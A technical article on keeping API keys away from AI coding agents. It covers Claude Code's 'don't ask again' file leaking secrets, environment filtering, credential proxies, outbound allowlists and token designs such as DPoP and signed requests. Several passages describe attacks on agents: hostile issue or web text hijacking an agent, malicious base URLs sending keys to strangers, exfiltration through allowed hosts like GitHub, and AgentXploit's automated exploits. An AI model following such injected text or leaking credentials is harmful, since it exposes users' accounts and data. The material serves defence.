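The function cloned Git repositories. It checked that the model had supplied a valid HTTPS address, then inserted the user's GitHub username and API key into it. Git then sent the key to the host in the address. Because the function accepted any HTTPS host, text that led the model to clone a repository on a stranger's server was enough to send the stranger the user's GitHub key.

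The repair is to check the host before attaching the token:

```
if host_of(url) == "github.com":
    clone(url, username, token)
else:
    clone(url)
```

`host_of` has to extract the host correctly, because an address can contain the text `github.com` and still lead elsewhere. The check won't affect most users, since a public project on another site doesn't need a GitHub token. Companies that run their own GitHub server would need to add its host name to the settings. The function could instead leave out the credentials and let Git get them from its credential helper, which is probably the better design because Git passes the helper the host name.

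AgentXploit is a system for finding such flaws. One agent searches the source code for ways that outside text could reach a sensitive operation, and another tries to exploit them on an isolated copy of the program. Liang and colleagues tested it on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects. It found and exploited 59.3% of them on average. Codex, running on the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex, reached 38.4%, or 46.3% with the same token budget as AgentXploit.

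In the AutoGPT case, Codex opened the right file and then moved on to a module for generating images. Its report didn't connect the host the model chose with the step that added the credentials. A human reviewer could easily miss that connection too, because each step looks reasonable on its own. This was one case with a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of what newer agents would miss.

AgentXploit also raises false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all its reports for one project by hand, and two of the five were wrong.

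### Keys saved in approved commands

The model sometimes writes the key into the command instead of using a variable, for example after the developer has pasted the key into the conversation. Even if the request goes to the right server, Claude Code can save the command's text, including the key.

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then writes a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, the developer's private settings file for the project. The rule may be a general pattern or the exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example much like this one:

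```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(curl --header \"Authorization: Bearer FAKE-KEY-3456\" https://api.example.com/v1/status)"
    ]
  }
}
```

In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file and found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, more than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. The rest included 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current Claude models and attributed it to Claude Code, not to the model.

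Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organizations were also affected. One organization had exposed the owner password for a medical-records app's database. The file had been public for at least 217 days in half of the repositories, according to The Hacker News, as quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

#### Why the published counts differ

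Press reports give several totals, and some confuse them.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,122 files | Public copies of the local settings file with at least one secret |
| 1,379 secrets | Different secrets in those files |
| 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | The 1,379, plus secrets in older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved agent conversations |
| 31,088 secrets in 23,276 projects | A separate count by GitGuardian of what people uploaded from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 |

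InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but that is the number of files. Its figure of 1,160 secrets found elsewhere fits the other counts, since 1,379 and 1,160 add up to 2,539. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* attributes more than two thousand secrets to developers who clicked "don't ask again", which is too many because the wider total includes secrets from conversations that people had saved and uploaded. The 1,379 figure is closer to the number the feature exposed, although some secrets in older versions of the file must have come from it too.

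GitGuardian's total is about twelve times Apiiro's. It includes secrets that are no longer public, so some of the gap may come from repositories that their owners have since deleted or made private. GitGuardian also checked whether the secrets worked, which Apiiro didn't do. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that 5,343, or about 17%, were valid when GitGuardian detected them. The only confirmation for Apiiro's secrets came from one organization, which said that its key had been live.

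GitGuardian's monthly count of the leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. The company said it didn't know why and referred the question to Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands in the past, and that the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". The team planned to prototype basic secret scanning, though it might not fully solve the problem.

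Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. The evidence is against this. Claude Code adds the file to the developer's global ignore list, which stays on one computer and has no effect if someone clones the project on another machine or if Git was already tracking the file. GitGuardian also examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, so people are unlikely to have written them all by hand.

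In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits the file itself. That is likely, but a co-author label doesn't show whether the developer asked for the commit.

Cherny recommended auto mode, which should reduce saved commands because it asks the user fewer questions. But Cherny replied "good catch" when a reader pointed out that auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command and save the answer.

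His other recommendation, secret scanning, would catch many of these leaks but not all. The scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, but 215 got past both. Scanners mostly look for the formats of known keys, but a database password typed into a command can be an ordinary word.

Anthropic had earlier warnings. A user filed a bug report in August 2025, and a bot closed it the following January for inactivity. In April 2026 Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* described the same file inside packages on the public npm registry, and iTnews reported 33 files with credentials in 30 packages. npm doesn't use the developer's global Git settings to choose which files go into a package, so Claude Code's precaution had no effect there.

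#### Cleaning up, and safer rules

Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up, because deleting the file leaves copies in the project's history and in forks. Each project should also list the file in its own `.gitignore`, which is copied with the project.

On GitLab, a company can also reject any upload that adds a file with that name. GitLab warns that this rule checks only new files, so the company has to remove existing copies first. A rule set for a whole group applies only to projects created afterwards.

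Apiiro also advises developers to approve patterns instead of exact commands, and to refer to secrets through environment variables. The advice about variables is sound, but a pattern can be too broad. `Bash(curl:*)` stores no key, but it lets the agent contact any server without asking. Approving an exact command that contains `$STATUS_KEY` instead of the key is safer, because the rule then covers one host and stores no secret. Menow's *Claude Code* sensibly suggests opening the file afterwards to check that Claude Code saved the variable's name and not its value.

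### Filtering the environment

If the shell has no key, a model-written command can't attach one from a variable. Codex has a setting for this, `shell_environment_policy`, which controls the environment variables it passes to any program it starts. OpenAI lets users begin with an empty environment or a trimmed one and then adjust it. A more permissive policy might look like this:

```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
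inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = false
exclude = ["AWS_*"]
```

The `inherit` line starts from the full environment. The next line, despite its awkward name, keeps Codex's automatic filter, which removes variables with `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN` in their names. The last line removes anything that begins with `AWS_`. By those rules, a command should receive the following:

| Variable | Passed on? | Reason |
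|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Yes | No rule matches it |
| `PAYMENTS_KEY` | No | Contains `KEY` |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | No | Contains `TOKEN` |
| `AWS_PROFILE` | No | Begins with `AWS_` |
| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | No | Contains `KEY`, though it isn't secret |
| `PGPASSWORD` | Yes | No rule matches it, though it holds a database password |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Yes | No rule matches it, though the address may include a password |

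Database passwords were the largest group that Apiiro reported in the local settings files. A user can close this gap by adding `*PASSWORD*` and `DATABASE_URL` to the `exclude` list. Claude Code's filter for commands that print MCP headers already covers names containing `PASSWORD`.

With this policy, the payments script would send an empty token, so a stranger who had changed the address would not get the key. But the script would also fail when the address was right, because the real service needs the key. The same thing happens to a private package that needs `NPM_TOKEN`, or to a `gh` command that relies on `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The error usually looks like a rejected login, and a developer who has forgotten the filter may spend time replacing a valid key.

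There are a few ways to give one task the key it needs:

- The `include_only` option limits the environment to a list of names. The automatic filter runs before it, so the list apparently can't bring back `PAYMENTS_KEY`. The user would have to turn the filter off and rely on the list alone, which is reasonable if the list is short.
- The `set` option gives a variable a fixed value. This suits a test key with no access to real data, because the configuration file stores the value as plain text.
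- The developer can run that one check in a separate terminal.

Pasting the key into the conversation also works and is the quickest fix, but it is the worst one because the model may write the key into a command. In Claude Code, carelessly choosing "don't ask again" then saves the key. A filter that breaks too many ordinary tasks could therefore lead to the kind of leak that Apiiro counted.

Filtering also doesn't protect secrets on the disk. A command can read a key from a project's `.env` file or from `~/.npmrc`, and Codex's own sign-in may be in `auth.json` in the developer's home directory. Limiting network access is more useful for these secrets. In the sandbox mode that lets Codex edit the project, commands have no outbound network access unless the user turns it on. Without that access, a command may still read a key but can't send it anywhere. The payments check and package downloads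 can't run without it.

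## 2025 and 2026: Keeping the key out of the agent's process

Filtering environment variables keeps a key away from the agent's commands, but commands that need the key then fail. A credential proxy avoids this problem by holding the key in a separate process and adding it to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without having the key. If a malicious base URL or shell command redirects a request, the attacker's server receives a dummy value or no credential.

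### How a credential proxy handles a request

Suppose the agent runs the payments script in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose traffic can leave only through the proxy. The developer has stored the real key in the proxy along with the key's host, `api.example.com`. Inside the sandbox, `PAYMENTS_KEY` contains only `PLACEHOLDER`.

1. The script sends its request with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.
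2. The proxy reads the destination host.
3. If the host matches the one stored with the key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.
4. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the host, checks the host's certificate and forwards the request.
5. The proxy passes the response back to the script.

```
# what the script sends
GET /v1/status HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER

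# what the proxy forwards
GET /v1/status HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer FAKE-KEY-7890
```

If a contributor has changed the address to `elsewhere.example`, the host doesn't match at step 3. The proxy refuses the request or forwards it with the placeholder, and does not send the key. This is host binding, but a program outside the sandbox does the check, so neither the project's files nor the model's commands can change the check.

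The proxy has to read a request to add a header, and HTTPS normally prevents that. One solution is to address the request to the proxy itself, as Claude Code does with a company gateway. The other is to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. Codex gained a feature of this kind on 20 May 2026. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes rules for each host that match decrypted requests by method and path and can change their headers.

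A credential proxy is a target because it holds many keys in one place. Attackers have tried to steal keys from LiteLLM gateways, for example. A proxy helps only if its operator keeps it patched and prevents the agent from changing its rules.

### Anthropic's proxies for cloud sessions

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The session needs access to the developer's GitHub repository, but the GitHub token never enters the machine. Git uses a substitute credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy, and the proxy replaces it with the real token.

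The proxy's rules have changed since Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described a proxy that also checked Git operations, for example that pushes went only to the session's configured branch. InfoQ (2025) reported the same check that November. By late 2026, according to Anthropic, the proxy rejected branch deletions and tag pushes but didn't limit which branches a push could update. Users who want that limit must set it with GitHub's branch protection rules.

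If text in an issue or a web page takes over the agent, the agent can't steal the GitHub token, but it may be able to push straight to the main branch. A CI job that builds the branch could then run the attacker's code with the project's secrets in its environment. Teams that use cloud sessions should therefore protect their main branch on GitHub.

The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It returns an error for any other repository, even if the request is to download a public project's source code. It also blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two API formats, so `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands that depend on it fail.

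#### Keys for other services

For other services, Anthropic offers network secrets. The user enters a key in the settings of a cloud environment, along with the hosts that may receive it. After a request leaves the virtual machine, a separate proxy adds the key. The key doesn't appear in the session's environment variables or files, and the user can't view it again after saving it.

Network secrets never apply to requests to Anthropic's own API, requests to public package registries such as `registry.npmjs.org` and `pypi.org`, or requests from the setup script that prepares the machine. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for excluding the registries, but the exclusion prevents a session from publishing packages with a key that it can't read. It also prevents a team from supplying its token for private npm packages as a network secret. If the team puts the token in an environment variable instead,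 any command in the session can read it.

Adding a secret also lets a session reach the secret's hosts, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them. In an environment that a company shares among its staff, the secret works in every session, whoever started it.

A company that runs agents on its own machines has to do this work itself. Anthropic says that self-hosted environments have no network secrets and that the company supplies the Git credentials.

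### OpenAI's secrets for hosted containers

OpenAI runs containers in which a model can execute shell commands on behalf of a developer's program. They have no outbound network access by default. A developer who turns it on lists the permitted domains and can attach a secret to any of them. This schematic policy, based on the format that OpenAI documents, would serve the payments check:

```json
"network_policy": {
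  "type": "allowlist",
  "allowed_domains": ["api.example.com"],
  "domain_secrets": [
    { "domain": "api.example.com", "name": "PAYMENTS_KEY", "value": "FAKE-KEY-7890" }
  ]
}
```

The model receives only the name `$PAYMENTS_KEY` and uses it in a command like an ordinary variable. A helper process that the model cannot access, which OpenAI calls a sidecar, supplies the real value only for the approved domain.

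A proxy protects the key in the outgoing request, but the service can return it in the response. Several of OpenAI's examples have the model call `httpbin.org/headers`, a public test page that returns the headers it receives, and report the result. Unless something removes the key from the response, the model will see it. OpenAI says raw values don't appear in anything the model can see, so the sidecar may remove them, but OpenAI doesn't explain how. Another example avoids the problem by asking only for the response's status code. Developers should be wary of attaching a key to a host that has such a debugging page.

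Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. Nothing the agent runs can leak them, but the agent also can't run tests that need them.

### Outbound allowlists

An outbound allowlist limits which hosts a program can contact. It also protects secrets that no proxy holds, such as a key in a project's `.env` file.

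If a user turns on network access for Codex's commands and does nothing else, the commands can reach any host. A second setting, `network_proxy`, limits them to a list. OpenAI described it as experimental in mid-2026. A configuration might look like this:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "**.example.com" = "allow", "old.example.com" = "deny" }
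```

Two asterisks match a domain and everything under it, while one asterisk matches only the names under it. A `deny` rule always overrides an `allow` rule. With these settings, Codex should treat requests as follows:

| Destination | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Allowed | `**.example.com` includes the domain itself |
| `api.example.com` | Allowed | `**.example.com` matches it |
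| `old.example.com` | Blocked | The `deny` rule overrides the `allow` rule |
| `elsewhere.example` | Blocked | No rule allows it |
| `example.com.elsewhere.example` | Blocked | It belongs to `elsewhere.example`, despite how it begins |
| `localhost` | Blocked | Codex blocks local addresses unless a rule names them exactly |

Codex blocks local and private addresses because a hostile command could otherwise use the developer's machine to reach a company's internal servers. It also looks up each permitted host name and blocks it if the result is a private address. A domain's owner can still defeat this check through DNS rebinding, which means returning a public address for the first lookup and a private one moments later. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk without eliminating it. The attack requires a permitted host, so it mainly threatens users whose rules are broad.

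Administrators can set their own list of domains in `requirements.toml`, a file that users can't override. Its `managed_allowed_domains_only` option makes Codex ignore any domains that users add.

The rules apply to commands Codex runs and programs those commands start. They probably don't apply to Codex's own requests to the model, so they wouldn't stop a wrong base URL from exposing the provider credential. Codex relies on its list of ignored project settings to prevent that.

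### When an allowed host also serves the attacker

An allowlist of host names restricts which services a command can reach, but not which accounts it can use there. If the list includes `github.com`, a hostile command can use the attacker's own GitHub token to upload the developer's files to the attacker's repository.

OpenAI warns developers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. OpenAI's own example on the same page allows `github.com`, where anyone can open an account. The advice is good but hard to follow, because a coding agent is much less useful without access to GitHub.

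Data can also leave through the model provider's own API. Anthropic's cloud sessions need the Anthropic API to work, so they can still contact it with network access turned off. Anthropic acknowledges that this "may allow data to exit the VM".

A proxy that reads requests can restrict what the agent does on a host, as well as which hosts it reaches. NVIDIA's guide to running Claude Code in the company's sandbox shows a policy that lets the agent read from `api.github.com` but blocks requests that would change anything. The agent's attempt to create a file fails, and the log records the method, the path and the rule that blocked it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* similarly advises users of Codex's cloud version to allow only the domains and methods they need.

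Allowing only read requests works well on a shared service like GitHub because the attacker can't see GitHub's logs, but it doesn't stop leaks to a server the attacker controls, since a read request can carry a secret in its URL. Anthropic's GitHub proxy limits API requests by repository, which also blocks uploads to an attacker's repository through the API. But if the attached repository is public, the agent can still publish a secret by pushing it there.

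### Misusing a key without reading it

A credential proxy adds the key to every request that meets its rules, including requests that an attacker has caused the model to write. If the payments key can issue refunds as well as check the service's status, a hijacked agent can do so too. The attacker never gets the key, so the misuse stops when the session ends, but the refunded money may be hard to recover.

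Narrower rules reduce this risk. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running agents in sandboxes, keeps the key for NVIDIA's model service outside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, only certain programs can use the key, and only to list the models or request an answer from one. A hijacked agent could still run up a bill, but it couldn't use the key for anything else the service offers.

Rules of this kind take effort to write, and someone has to update them when the service changes. A simpler precaution is to store a key with few permissions in the proxy. The proxy then only needs to check the host, and the service rejects any request outside the key's permissions.

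### Credentials that are worth less to the wrong server

A proxy is often impractical on a developer's laptop, where the agent runs alongside the developer's other programs. Service providers can also reduce the damage from a leak by issuing credentials that are of little use to a thief.

#### Short lifetimes

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer workload identity federation, which lets automated jobs exchange an identity token for a short-lived access token, much as PyPI's trusted publishing does. Both companies' access tokens are still bearer tokens.

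An Anthropic administrator can set an access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with one hour as the default. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* also limits the lifetime to twice the time left on the identity token. If the administrator allows an hour but the identity token has five minutes left, the access token lasts ten minutes. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, an OpenAI access token lasts at most an hour and never longer than the identity token.

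A short token lifetime helps only after the agent stops sending tokens to the wrong server. Anthropic's client libraries renew a token two minutes before it expires, so an agent with a wrong base URL could send the stranger a new ten-minute token about every eight minutes. If a project's file could also change the separate address used for the token exchange, the stranger would receive the identity token and could try to exchange it.

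A team that sets up federation but leaves `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in a CI job keeps sending the key, with no warning, because Anthropic's libraries use the key ahead of federation. According to OpenAI, Codex instead uses federation and ignores API keys and stored sign-ins if either of its federation variables is present. Codex's order is safer because a half-finished migration produces an error that someone will notice.

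#### Permissions that the server enforces

Anthropic's federated tokens are short-lived, but by default they have the same access as an API key for the same Workspace. OpenAI lets an administrator restrict its tokens further, for example to calling models.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a stricter design for companies that run agents in their own sandboxes. The process in the sandbox needs a credential to connect to OpenAI, so OpenAI issues one that permits only that connection. OpenAI tells developers to assume that code written by the agent can read this credential. The company's main key stays outside the sandbox. For other services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, another name for a credential proxy.

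A hostile project can't change restrictions enforced by the server, so they are more dependable than restrictions in the agent. For example, Backslash Security found that Claude Code's automation token can't manage API keys.

#### Tokens for one named service

An agent can use the RFC 8707 parameter to ask for a token that names one server, as with Codex's `oauth_resource` setting. The MCP specification requires a server to reject tokens that name another server and forbids it to pass the agent's token on to services behind it. A server that needs to call GitHub therefore has to get its own GitHub token.

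OpenAI always checks that an identity token names the expected audience. In Anthropic's rules, the audience is one of several conditions an administrator can set, and it apparently isn't required. Administrators should set it, because otherwise Anthropic might accept a token that the job had obtained for a different service.

Naming the service still doesn't protect a provider credential, which a thief would use at the provider itself.

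#### Proof-of-possession tokens

RFC 9449 addresses that gap with a method called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The login service ties the access token to the public one. With each request, the client sends the token and a short signed statement, called a proof:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/v1/responses",
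  "iat": 1790000000,
  "jti": "unique-id-1",
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token"
}
```

The proof's fields contain the request's method and address, the time, a single-use identifier and a hash of the token. The provider checks that the proof was signed with the private key tied to the token and that the address is its own.

Suppose a changed base URL sends this request to `elsewhere.example`. The client signs a proof for the address it is contacting, so that site's operator receives a token and a proof that names `elsewhere.example`. The provider rejects the pair if the operator presents them, and the operator can't sign a new proof without the private key. A hostile command on the developer's machine might still steal that key, unless the client stores it in hardware that never releases it.

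#### Signed requests

Amazon's cloud services have long used signed requests. The client holds a secret but doesn't send it. In simplified form, the client calculates:

```
message   = method + path + host + time + hash(body)
signature = HMAC-SHA256(signing_key, message)
```

The client uses HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a key with a message to give a short value, to derive a signing key from the secret, the date, the region and the service. It then signs the request with that key. Amazon also has the secret, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but nobody can work back from the signature to the secret.

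The signature covers the host and the body. A stranger who receives a misdirected request can't forward it to Amazon, because it is signed for the wrong host, and can't change the question in the body without invalidating the signature. Amazon also rejects most requests that arrive more than about five minutes after their timestamp.

### One misdirected request with four credentials

Suppose an agent sends one model request to `elsewhere.example` and the developer then corrects the address. The table compares what the receiver can do afterwards. The first three rows use Anthropic's credentials, and the last uses a request signed with Amazon's method.

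| Credential | What the receiver can do with it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | Make model requests at the owner's expense and use the files in the key's Workspace | Until the owner revokes the key |
| Claude Code sign-in token | Make model requests as the user, read the user's profile, upload files and open Claude Code sessions, but not create API keys | Until the token expires or the owner revokes it |
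| Ten-minute federated token with default permissions | The same as with an API key for that Workspace | The rest of the ten minutes |
| Signed request | Nothing at the provider, because the signature is for the wrong host | No time at all |

The second row has no figure, so a developer who suspects a leak shouldn't wait for the sign-in token to expire.

The one exception for signed requests is a hostile proxy that decrypts traffic on its way to the right host. The proxy receives a valid signature for that host and could resend the same request for a few minutes, but it would get only another response to it.

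None of the four credentials protects the conversation and source code in the body of the request.

The server that receives the request also writes the response, which may be the greater danger. An agent treats the response as the model's next instructions, so a hostile server can propose a command that reads other secrets from the disk. The only defences against this are the agent's permission system and sandbox. Signing requests makes it much harder to steal a provider credential, but an agent still needs a rule about which servers to take instructions from.

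### Which model providers offer alternatives in late 2026

The main alternatives to a static API key are these:

| Provider | Alternative | Lifetime | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Workload identity federation | 1 minute to 24 hours | Jobs with an identity from a cloud provider, GitHub Actions, Okta or a similar service |
| Anthropic | App Attest | 1 hour | iOS and macOS apps, for model requests only |
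| OpenAI | Workload identity federation for the API | Up to 1 hour | Jobs with an identity from a supported service |
| OpenAI | Federation with a client certificate | Up to 1 hour | API jobs at organizations that have set up certificates |
| OpenAI | Federation for Codex (beta) | Short-lived | Managed ChatGPT workspaces, on request |
| OpenRouter | Workload identity federation | Short-lived | Business and Enterprise customers |

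OpenRouter describes the same kind of exchange as the others, and its access token is also a bearer token. None of the federated tokens in the table use DPoP, and OpenAI explicitly says its own do not.

OpenAI's certificate option comes closest. The job proves its identity with a certificate instead of an identity token, and must then present an accepted certificate and the access token with every API request. Presenting a certificate doesn't reveal its private key, so a stranger who received a misdirected request would have the token but couldn't use it at the address that requires the certificate. However, OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately, so the token would apparently also work with any other certificate that the organization accepts.

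Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to several companies' models, accepts signed requests. OpenAI says Codex has a built-in Bedrock provider that can use the developer's Amazon profile. Bedrock has also accepted bearer-style API keys since 2025, so developers must choose signing to get its benefit. Google's and Microsoft's clouds use their own sign-in systems, which normally issue bearer tokens that last about an hour.

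Federation also makes a stolen token easier to trace. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes giving each job its own identity and audit trail instead of a shared key. But Anthropic warns that federation is only as secure as the service that issues the identities. If a permanent cloud key can create identity tokens, someone can steal and use that key just as they could a permanent API key.

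A developer at a laptop usually has no identity that the provider recognizes, so these options mostly suit automated jobs. Anthropic lets people choose an expiry date when they create a key, with presets that start at three hours, and lets organizations restrict the IP addresses their keys work from. Someone trying an unfamiliar project could create a three-hour key for it, in a Workspace that contains no files. If the project sent that key to a stranger, the stranger could use it for at most three hours.
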